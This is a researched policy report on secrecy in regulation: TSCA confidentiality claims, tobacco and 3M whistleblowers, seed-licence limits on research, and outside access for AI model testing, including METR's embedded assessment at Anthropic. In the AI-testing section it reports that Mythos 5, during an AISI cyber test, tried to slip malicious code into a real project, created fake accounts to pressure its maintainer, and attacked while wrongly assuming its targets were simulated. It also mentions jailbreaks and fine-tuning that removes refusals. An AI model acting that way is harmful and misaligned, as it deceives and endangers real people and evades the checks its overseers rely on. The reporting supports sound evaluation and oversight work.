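Wiley advised companies to check the list even if they didn't remember filing a claim, because the EPA's notice might have reached no one after a merger or a change of staff. It also suggested letting a claim lapse if the information was no longer sensitive. The expiry rule will probably do the most good with these claims, because a company has little reason to withdraw an old claim that takes no effort to keep, but may not bother to write a new justification for a secret it no longer needs. A company that still wants secrecy can ask again, and the claim continues if the EPA is late with its answer.

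The automatic limit doesn't apply to claims made before June 2016. The EPA can review some of those claims, and must do so if someone requests the information or if the agency finds that the chemical poses an unreasonable risk. Otherwise, a study from the 1990s can stay secret longer than one filed last year.

Congress may change TSCA again. The EPA's authority to charge companies TSCA fees was due to expire in June 2026, and in January Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026* (2026) predicted bills to extend it and to address the backlog of new chemicals awaiting review. By August the Senate was considering an overhaul, and more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged senators not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). Democrats then won both houses in the November elections,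 according to Aidala's *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026). Any bill that loosens the 2016 rules will probably be harder to pass in the new Congress.

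## Tobacco and chemical whistleblowers and what protected them

Regulators can publish only the evidence that companies give them. Some of the most damaging evidence about tobacco and chemicals came from employees who knew of results that nobody outside their company had seen. Several had signed confidentiality agreements.

### Rats that pressed a lever for nicotine

Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, in April 1980 to help find a nicotine substitute that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart. DeNoble testified in the federal fraud case that all of the company's nicotine research assumed people smoked mainly for that rewarding effect (*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*). Before he and his colleague Paul Mele could compare substitutes with nicotine, they needed a good way to measure how much rats wanted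 nicotine.

DeNoble's group ran a tube into a rat's vein and put the animal in a chamber with two levers, one that delivered a dose of nicotine and one that did nothing. If a drug is rewarding, the rat presses the lever that delivers it more often and keeps pressing. Earlier researchers had used food to induce rats to take nicotine, so it was hard to tell whether the rats wanted the drug itself. DeNoble's group used no food and delivered each dose in three or four seconds instead of 11 to 13, and the rats still pressed the lever.

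The group then gave some rats mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and those rats did not take nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks nicotine's effects only outside the brain, kept taking it. The reward therefore came from nicotine's action on the brain.

The experiment used about 18 rats and did not prove that nicotine is addictive. Self-administration is only one sign that people may abuse a drug, and the rats worked less hard for nicotine than rats do for cocaine. But rats don't work very hard for alcohol either, so a weak effect in rats is little evidence of how strong the effect is in people. The laboratory also found that nicotine and acetaldehyde, another component of smoke, were more rewarding together than the sum of their separate effects. For a time, the scientists had to call acetaldehyde by the code name E-44.

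One result suited the company because it suggested that nicotine did not cause physical dependence. Rats that had regularly received nicotine showed no change in behaviour when it was taken away. DeNoble's manager called this finding "most important for PM and the industry", and DeNoble testified that it was the only study the company encouraged him to publish.

### A paper withdrawn twice

In January 1983 Philip Morris let DeNoble submit the lever-pressing study to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it after peer review. Two months before publication, managers told him to withdraw it. That November a senior executive, Shep Pollack, came to watch the rats and asked whether the result meant nicotine was addicting. Before DeNoble could reply, a company lawyer told him not to answer.

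On April 5, 1984, DeNoble's manager ordered him to stop all experiments and kill the animals. DeNoble says he was told the work conflicted with the industry's position in litigation. SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only* describes a report that supports this, in which Shook, Hardy & Bacon, an industry law firm, explained to a Philip Morris official why the two scientists' studies endangered the industry.

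DeNoble and Mele had signed confidentiality agreements, and DeNoble's had no end date. He asked for permission to publish in 1985, and Philip Morris refused. The next year the two men presented some of the work at conferences anyway and sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology*. A company lawyer wrote in April that they had breached their agreements, and in September threatened action over any further breach. One paper, on where in the brain nicotine acts, had already gone to press. DeNoble withdrew the other, the lever-pressing study, for the second time. It had still not appeared in a journal when he testified in the fraud case about twenty years later.

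The study became public in 1994, when the FDA was considering whether to regulate cigarettes. FDA commissioner David Kessler revealed the study's existence at a hearing of Henry Waxman's House subcommittee in late March, and Waxman released it days later, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Deseret News' *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine* reports that Waxman thought the company probably had no legal duty to publish it. Philip Morris replied that it had not generally censored DeNoble, who did publish some of his nicotine research while he worked there.

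On April 14 the heads of seven tobacco companies appeared before the subcommittee. The transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* shows them denying, one after another, that nicotine is addictive. Under pressure, they also agreed to hand over their animal research. The Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994) reports that the head of R.J. Reynolds was threatened with a subpoena when he refused to include trade secrets.

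Philip Morris released DeNoble and Mele from their agreements, and they testified in public on April 28. DeNoble had already met Waxman's staff in March and Kessler in early April, so he took some of the risk before the company released him. Steve Parrish, a Philip Morris executive, told reporters that every industrial laboratory keeps secrets "for competitive reasons", according to the Roanoke Times (1994). That is a fair reason to hide a nicotine substitute the company might have sold, but it does not explain why Philip Morris suppressed a study of how rats respond to ordinary nicotine, which would have taught a rival nothing about making a better cigarette.

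### The papers Merrell Williams copied

Merrell Williams was in a weaker legal position than DeNoble because he had taken documents. As a paralegal at a Louisville law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, he secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's files. The firm sued him and obtained an injunction barring him from disclosing them.

The copies still got out, and in May 1994 a box of 4,000 pages reached Stanton Glantz, the UCSF professor who later helped put them online. According to PBS, the return address was "Mr. Butts", a comic-strip character who urges children to smoke. By then, news organisations and anti-smoking members of Congress had also received company documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994) describes how Brown & Williamson searched for Williams that month after he failed to appear for court-ordered questioning.

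The injunction could expose Williams to punishment but couldn't bring the copies back. The encyclopedia entry *Documents* notes that Brown & Williamson also went to court to recover the documents but failed to stop their publication. Glantz's group described them in a series of papers in the medical journal *JAMA* in July 1995. The introduction to the series, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), lists the sources of the material as an anonymous sender, Congress, and the private papers of a former officer of British American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson's parent company. Because the evidence came from several sources, a court order against one person could do little to keep it secret.

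A whistleblower law would probably not have protected Williams, because clients need to trust the staff of their law firms, and few legislatures would give a paralegal a general right to copy confidential files. The documents he copied were more persuasive than a witness would have been, since readers could judge them without deciding whether he was honest.

### Jeffrey Wigand's contracts

Jeffrey Wigand started as Brown & Williamson's head of research in January 1989. As he recounted in *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections* (2007), he expected to develop a safer cigarette. That September he met scientists from British American Tobacco's other companies in Vancouver. They talked openly about addiction and disease, and the minutes were 12 pages long. A company lawyer who had not attended rewrote them as two and a half pages. The parent company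 then put lawyers in charge of reviewing scientific reports and moved the work on safer cigarettes to Britain.

Wigand stayed for three more years. In 1992 a draft government report classified coumarin, a flavouring in the company's pipe tobacco, as a carcinogen. Wigand wrote a memo urging the company to remove it, and he says it fired him in March 1993 because of this dispute.

Wigand's employment contract had a secrecy clause. In September Brown & Williamson sued him under it for telling another employee what his salary was, and stopped his severance pay and health insurance. One of his daughters had a serious medical condition. To get the benefits back, he signed a stricter agreement that let him discuss the company's internal affairs only if one of its lawyers was present or had approved what he would say. Withholding benefits enforced silence better than the threat of damages, because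 he would lose his daughter's insurance long before a court ruled.

The agreement did not stop him from answering a legal demand for testimony. He gave evidence to the Justice Department about cigarettes less likely to start fires, with a company lawyer in the room. He told congressional staff that they would have to subpoena him. In April 1994 he watched his former boss, Thomas Sandefur, testify under oath to Waxman's subcommittee that nicotine was not addictive. The next month he began secretly advising the FDA, entering its offices under assumed names.

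Wigand recorded an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in August 1995. According to the programme's transcript in the Congressional Record (1996), CBS's managers stopped the broadcast because they feared a multibillion-dollar suit for "tortious interference", a claim that an outsider wrongfully caused someone to break a contract. A broadcaster sued for libel can win by proving that its story is true, but truth was a less certain defence here because the alleged wrong was getting Wigand to break his agreement. The agreement therefore kept a network that had never signed it from airing the interview. CBS may have had other motives. Wigand pointed out that its principal owners also controlled the tobacco company Lorillard, and that Westinghouse had offered to buy the network.

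Mississippi was suing the tobacco companies, and its lawyers subpoenaed Wigand in November. Brown & Williamson went to court in two states to stop the deposition. The Mississippi Supreme Court allowed it, but a Kentucky court ordered that he be held in contempt if he testified. He testified anyway and wasn't jailed. The Mississippi court sealed the deposition, but the Wall Street Journal obtained a copy and published it in January 1996. CBS then broadcast its interview with him.

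Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for theft of trade secrets and gave news organisations a 500-page dossier attacking his character. The Journal investigated the claims and found "scant evidence" for them. By then he was working as a schoolteacher, and his wife had told him she would file for divorce.

Brown & Williamson's lawsuit against Wigand ended in June 1997 without a ruling on whether he had been entitled to speak. Attorneys general from 39 states were negotiating a $368 billion settlement with the industry, and they refused to complete it unless the company dropped the case. Congress never passed the legislation the settlement needed, but the company had already dropped its suit.

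### Two scientists at 3M

Richard Purdy, an environmental specialist at 3M, resigned in March 1999 over the company's handling of PFOS, a chemical related to PFOA that 3M used to make its Scotchgard stain repellent. He sent a copy of his resignation letter to the EPA. He called PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB". Scientists had found it in the blood of young eagles that had eaten only fish from remote lakes, which suggested it was spreading through the food chain.

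3M had already filed a substantial-risk report in May 1998. Purdy complained that the company had told the EPA only that PFOS was in the blood of animals, and had left out the details that made the findings in eagles alarming. An EPA official reading the report would have had no reason to ask for more. Purdy also wrote that 3M had told staff not to write down their thoughts about the chemicals because of how their speculation might look in a lawsuit.

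In May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS. It's hard to know how much Purdy contributed to this decision, since 3M was also sending the EPA data. Because he had resigned, the company could no longer threaten to fire him, but he also lost access to new results.

Kris Hansen was a chemist at 3M when her manager asked her, in 1997, to measure PFOS in the blood of the company's workers. For comparison she tested blood from ordinary donors, which should have been clean, and found PFOS there too. She suspected faulty equipment and repeated the work, but got the same result. Old blood samples from Korean War era military recruits had none, which suggested that people had begun to absorb PFOS since then.

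In 2024 Hansen told the journalist Sharon Lerner that 3M executives had questioned her findings and assured her that PFOS was harmless, and that she was later limited to tests other people requested. She believed the assurances and stayed at 3M for more than two decades. She learned only much later that 3M scientists had identified PFOS in the public's blood in the 1970s. A company may not need to silence its employees if it divides the evidence among them. A law against retaliation could have done little for Hansen in 1999, because she didn't know there was a history to disclose.

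### The EPA's own scientists

Regulators' employees can face similar pressure. In June 2021, four scientists who assessed new chemicals at the EPA complained to Congress and the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog. They said managers had altered their risk assessments, sometimes deleting hazards the scientists had identified, and had punished them for objecting.

TSCA's penalties for disclosing trade secrets restricted what the scientists could make public. They could describe how managers had changed an assessment but might not be free to name the chemical. They could speak more safely to the inspector general, because that office could see the unredacted files. Federal employees also have their own whistleblower law. In September 2024 the inspector general upheld some of the scientists' claims of retaliation, more than three years after they complained.

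### TSCA's employee-protection clause

Section 23 of TSCA forbids an employer to fire or otherwise punish an employee for starting or testifying in a proceeding to enforce the Act, or for assisting in other action to carry out its purposes. It does not protect an employee who deliberately breaks the Act without the employer's direction.

The employee has 30 days from the retaliation to file a complaint with the Labor Department, where OSHA investigates. The department can order the employer to reinstate the employee with back pay and to pay compensation and legal costs. It can also award exemplary damages, which punish the employer. The Act sets a 90-day target for a decision. Some newer whistleblower laws let the employee take the case to a jury if the department is late, but this Act doesn't. OSHA typically receives only a handful of complaints a year under this clause, too few to calculate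 a meaningful success rate.

None of the tobacco employees could have used the clause, because Congress exempted tobacco from the Act. Even without the exemption, the clause would have fitted their cases badly. DeNoble would have had until May 5, 1984, to complain about losing his laboratory, and would have had to show that Philip Morris closed it because he was helping to enforce the law, when he had been doing the research the company hired him to do. Wigand would have had a month to complain after Brown & Williamson fired him, but he says that becoming a whistleblower was "the last thing on my mind" when he was fired.

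At 3M, Purdy would have had to prove that the company had in effect forced him out, and Hansen kept her job. A right to reinstatement is of little use to people who have resigned or don't want to go back. The clause also doesn't give anyone a general right to publish a company's research, or protect a broadcaster from a claim over a source's broken contract.

The tobacco whistleblowers owed most of their protection to people with power over the companies. Waxman could threaten executives with a subpoena, and the attorneys general could refuse to sign a settlement that the industry badly wanted. Journalists published the evidence, so the companies could not take it back, although the CBS case also showed that a contract can frighten a news organisation. In the same dispute, one court ordered Wigand to keep silent and another let him speak.

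This kind of help depends on timing. DeNoble broke his agreement in 1986, when Congress was not investigating nicotine, and received threatening letters. Eight years later he told much the same story to a subcommittee that wanted to hear it, and the company let him talk. An employee with equally good evidence about an industry that nobody is suing or investigating would be as exposed as DeNoble was in 1986.

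Wigand's delay in coming forward is the best argument for a whistleblower statute, even though statutes did so little in these cases. He told Congress in 2007 that he would probably have come forward after his first year at Brown & Williamson, in 1990, if he had been sure of protection for himself and his family. The public did not hear what he knew until 1996. He was urging Congress to pass a whistleblower bill when he testified, so he had a reason to stress the harm done by the lack of one, but his account is plausible.

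## Repeating a safety test when the developer controls the model

Scientists could check the mouse experiments on cigarette tar because anyone could buy cigarettes. Genetically modified corn seed was also on sale, but American buyers had to sign an agreement that protected the seed company's patents and prohibited research the company had not approved.

In February 2009, 24 scientists who study corn insects complained to the EPA, which regulates crops engineered to make their own insecticide. They wrote that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". According to Scientific American's *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?*, most stayed anonymous because they still needed the companies' cooperation to get seed. Their spokesman, the Cornell entomologist Elson Shields, told the agency that companies granted or refused permission based on how friendly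 they thought a scientist was to the technology. In *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research*, a New York Times article from the time, the entomologist Ken Ostlie said that Syngenta had withdrawn its permission for a study of corn and rootworms, which then had to stop.

Allowing only some studies distorts the evidence much as publishing only some does, but at an earlier stage. Even if every approved study is honest, the EPA hears mostly from scientists the companies expected to be sympathetic, and nobody can count the studies that were never started.

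After the complaint, the seed industry's trade association drew up principles for research on seed already on sale. Companies began to sign agreements covering a whole university, so that its scientists did not need approval for each study. *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (Resilience, May 2010) reported that Monsanto and others had made concessions, but that researchers still found them reluctant to allow independent analysis. University-wide agreements take away a company's power to choose who studies its seed and what they investigate. They don't help before seed goes on sale, when a regulator most needs the evidence.

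Someone who tests a closed AI model has less control than a scientist with a seed licence, who at least had the seed. The tester has only an account on the developer's computers, and the developer can change the model or close the account halfway through the study.

### What a repeat test requires

Suppose a developer reports that its new model completed 65% of a set of hacking tasks. To repeat the test, an outsider needs the same version of the model, since developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. The settings matter as well. They include how long the model may reason, which software tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. If the model has a 10% chance of completing each task on any one attempt, and the developer counts a task as complete when at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is

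$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

An outsider who allows one attempt will get about 10%, and may wrongly conclude that the developer exaggerated.

The outsider also needs the scoring rule and the exact prompts, including any standing instructions that the developer places before the user's request. Developers often use a second AI model to score the answers, and repeating the test faithfully then requires that model and its instructions too.

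Safeguards can change a safety test's result more than anything else. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network without planting any weakness in it, then tested whether two OpenAI models could find a way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both did. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it warns that the results do not describe the public versions. An ordinary customer has only the public versions and therefore can't check the finding.

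With the right access, a repeat can reveal more than the original test. In July 2026, during one of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results. The repeats make it hard to believe that the July incident was a fluke.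 Anthropic also published its own analysis, so readers can compare the developer's account with the tester's.

### What each kind of access can check

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Researchers also speak of "outside-the-box" access to the material around a model, such as training data, logs and internal documents.

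| Access | A claim it can check | A claim it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model refused every request on a given list | No rewording would have got an answer |
| Grey-box | The model is very unlikely to give one particular dangerous answer to one request | Further training would not bring out a dangerous ability |
| White-box | A given kind of further training does not bring out that ability | The developer's own earlier tests found nothing alarming |
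| Outside-the-box | The test questions were not in the training data | The model will behave safely in a new situation |

A small calculation shows what the second level adds to the first. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 10,000 requests. A black-box tester who sends the request 1,000 times will probably never see it:

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 90\%.$$

A service that receives the request a million times would still give the answer about 100 times. A grey-box tester can calculate the answer's probability from the model's token probabilities without waiting for it to appear, but only for an answer the tester has thought of.

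White-box access matters because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals, and a thief who stole the weights could do this as easily as a tester. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any well-equipped laboratory can run such a test. These models are the closest AI equivalent to cigarettes, which outside laboratories can buy and test. But outsiders can't learn from the weights what the developer's staff found in their own tests. To learn that, they need documents or an embedded assessment with access close to an employee's.

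A short testing period limits what testers can find at every level. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some other assessments have lasted more than 20 business days. Testers need time to adapt their tools to a new model and to rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. When they report after a few days that they found no dangerous ability, they may not have got the model to perform at its best.

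### Terms of service and the safe harbor

Most outside researchers use ordinary accounts with no special access. Developers' terms of service typically forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but a researcher has to make such attempts to test whether the safeguards work. Because the researcher's requests are much the same as an attacker's, an automated system may suspend the account. The researcher then cannot finish the study, and opening a second account may breach the terms again. The researcher could also be sued, and even a small risk of a lawsuit is enough to deter a doctoral student without a lawyer.

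In March 2024, more than a hundred researchers and other experts signed an open letter, *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation*, calling on AI companies to commit to two protections. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from being sued if they followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. Because a company cannot easily tell a researcher from an attacker, the proposal would let independent bodies such as universities vouch for applicants and give suspended researchers a fair appeal. If the company chose whom to protect, it could favour friendly researchers, as Shields said the seed companies did.

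*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a system for reporting flaws that researchers find in AI models. At present, one tester may email a single company while another posts the same flaw on social media. Under the proposal, a standard report would identify the affected system and describe the flaw well enough for others to reproduce it. Each developer would run a disclosure programme with a safe harbour for researchers, and a coordination centre would pass reports to other companies, since a trick that works on one model often works on its rivals. Software companies have handled security holes in a similar way for decades, but a programmer can often close a hole with a few lines of code, whereas an AI developer may have no reliable way to remove a harmful behaviour from a model.

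Existing protection is uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised not to take legal action against security researchers who follow their disclosure rules, but they wrote those promises with conventional security flaws in mind, such as a bug that exposes customers' data. When OpenAI began paying for bug reports in 2023, it excluded problems with what its models say. Google's 2025 reward programme for AI flaws also excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic has paid testers to find jailbreaks, at first by invitation. Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbors for third-party evaluators in June 2025. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed them among the steps that policymakers and developers needed to take. Brundage and colleagues would protect only evaluators who follow established best practices, and they warn against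 leaving a gap in liability. Requiring best practices is sensible because a promise that covered anyone who claimed to be doing research would also cover attackers.

### Models that change or disappear

Researchers with secure accounts can still lose access to the model they are studying. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that about a hundred research papers had used. After complaints, it kept Codex available to researchers through a special programme. Without that reversal, nobody outside OpenAI could have rerun the experiments in those papers.

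A dispute later that year showed why old versions are worth keeping. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% in March to 2% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried numbers that weren't, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The model's usual answer had changed, but it had not lost an ability, because neither version could really tell primes from other numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor could find the mistake because OpenAI still offered both versions under separate dated names.

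Charnock and colleagues recommend that testers be able to keep using a model after the developer has replaced it. Such access also makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes later tests possible, but does not by itself let outsiders run the models.

Model updates also cause problems when people keep relying on an old test result. Brundage and colleagues say an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to be listed with its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Toxicologists don't have this problem with vinyl chloride, because the substance doesn't change.

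Outsiders can repeat a test on an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access. Yet the results matter most before release, because the developer can still delay it or add safeguards.

### The British testers' access in autumn 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading developers' models before release since it was founded in 2023, but only with the developers' agreement. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to the institute. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute had tested OpenAI's Astra that same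 week. Some in Britain feared that only the US government would review frontier models in future, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. The institute could presumably have opened an account like any customer, but it could then have tested the models only with their safeguards on.

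Stan (2026) explains in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a fair reason for a short delay, since a model good at hacking could expose weaknesses in government networks. But a senior official also told Politico that the policy applied "because they're American companies", which is a claim about who should control the models and has little to do with security.

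The companies' motives are harder to judge, because neither explained its position when reporters asked. Outsiders could not tell whether each had complied reluctantly or welcomed the excuse. Anthropic had reason to be careful, because the government had used export controls against its models that summer. The US government was also gaining influence over access to models. In May it had signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that companies needed government approval to join the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes for restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

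The administration soon withdrew the request, according to an October 12 Straits Times report that cited the Telegraph (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). By early December, the institute had published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) drew on its testing of models before deployment.

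In the seed dispute, companies withheld the product from scientists who might embarrass them. Here a government asked for the delay, and the evidence doesn't show that either developer tried to hide a result. The effect on the testers was similar, because they had no legal right to the models and could only negotiate.

### The security case against wide access

Developers have some good reasons to restrict testers. A tester given a model without safeguards could use it to plan a cyberattack, or could lose control of it to someone who would. Grey-box access has subtler risks. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design by analysing the probabilities it returns, and a competitor would value those details. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising outsiders also takes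 time from the developer's security staff, who may already be scarce.

The July incident strengthens this case because it happened at one of the best-funded testing bodies in the world. AISI's staff were testing whether Mythos 5 was dangerous, and their test let it act against real people. The institute says no real-world harm resulted, and it has since improved its monitoring and the sandboxes meant to confine a model during tests. If thousands of laboratories had similar access, some would surely be less careful.

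Most of the proposed answers let testers examine a model without taking a copy. The developer can offer some grey-box and white-box tools through an API, letting testers request a measurement or a fine-tuning run while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Testers can read sensitive documents in a guarded room on the developer's premises. Their accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record every file they open. Charnock and colleagues, who describe these controls, also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This argument is weak. Companies volunteer for the degree of access they are comfortable with, so their volunteering is little evidence that they would benefit from granting more.

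None of these controls proves that the model under test is the one the public will use. The confusion over Llama 4's special Chatbot Arena variant shows that a difference between the two can matter. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from them. Changing even one number in the weights produces a different code, but nobody can work back from the code to the weights. With each answer the model gives, the developer then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the answer came from weights with that fingerprint and reveals nothing else about them. If the developer did the same for its public service, anyone could confirm that testers and customers had used the same model.

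Such proofs still require too much computation to be practical for a frontier model. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip, is less demanding. It can run the test without showing the weights to the tester or the test questions to the developer, and can certify which program it ran. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves still need all the parties online at once, and that these tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. A matching fingerprint covers only the weights, so a developer could still change the filters or standing instructions around the model, which can alter its behaviour considerably.

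### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, examines what followed 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy documents or decisions, but only one case involved binding action.

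Developers may have acted on some of the 154 findings behind the 86% figure, because the researchers counted a response only if the company publicly described a particular fix, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a problem, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, would count as having done nothing. Casper is not a neutral observer, since he has argued for deeper access in other papers, including the one by Charnock and colleagues. However, the counting rules are strict enough that a critic could reapply them and compare the totals.

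Repeating the original tests would settle many of these cases. If a flaw that an evaluator found in one version is gone from the next, the developer probably fixed it, whether or not it announced the fix. An evaluator who had only one week of access before release cannot repeat the tests on the next version.

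## Evaluators inside the companies and the right to redact their reports

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff of METR, a non-profit AI evaluator in Berkeley, worked inside Anthropic on an embedded assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Unlike most testers, who study a finished model, METR was studying the company that builds the models. It could not have done this from outside, because the evidence was in unreleased models, internal records and the experience of Anthropic's staff.

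The speed of research matters for safety because AI that helps build better AI could leave people less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour. On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that is about half a person-year of work. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the staff's use of AI. METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also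 includes measurements from the main stages of training and forecasts of a future model's results. METR called the access unprecedented.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, the units in which developers measure and bill model use, and spent most of them on analysing the data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donors fund METR's work and that other AI companies have also given it access and tokens. That puts METR in a stronger position than Industrial Bio-Test, which needed its clients' repeat business to survive. But METR still needs the companies to grant it access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

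METR had already criticised Anthropic once that year. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about model use. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic still invited METR in three months later. This is mildly reassuring, though an evaluator with less standing might not expect the same treatment.

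METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Such conflicts will probably be common, since a frontier developer might want to hire anyone able to assess its research.

### How fast the models were improving

METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A year of progress at the old rate would take about nine months at 1.3 times that rate, six months at twice the rate, and four months at three times.

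The main published evidence is AECI, an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. It is Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. On many of the benchmarks, models also already answer nearly every question correctly, so further gains hardly show. The published numbers are therefore consistent with a modest acceleration.

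METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%, and called that judgment substantially uncertain. If the different causes simply add up, a doubling in which AI accounts for 80% of the increase means that AI alone raised the rate to

$$1 + 0.8 \times (2 - 1) = 1.8 \text{ times}$$

its old level. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

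Even with the redactions, outsiders got evidence of a speed-up that they could not have found for themselves. The scores of internal models make it hard to argue that Anthropic's Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. The result surprised well-informed people, including METR's own team, which had not expected substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

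### What Anthropic removed

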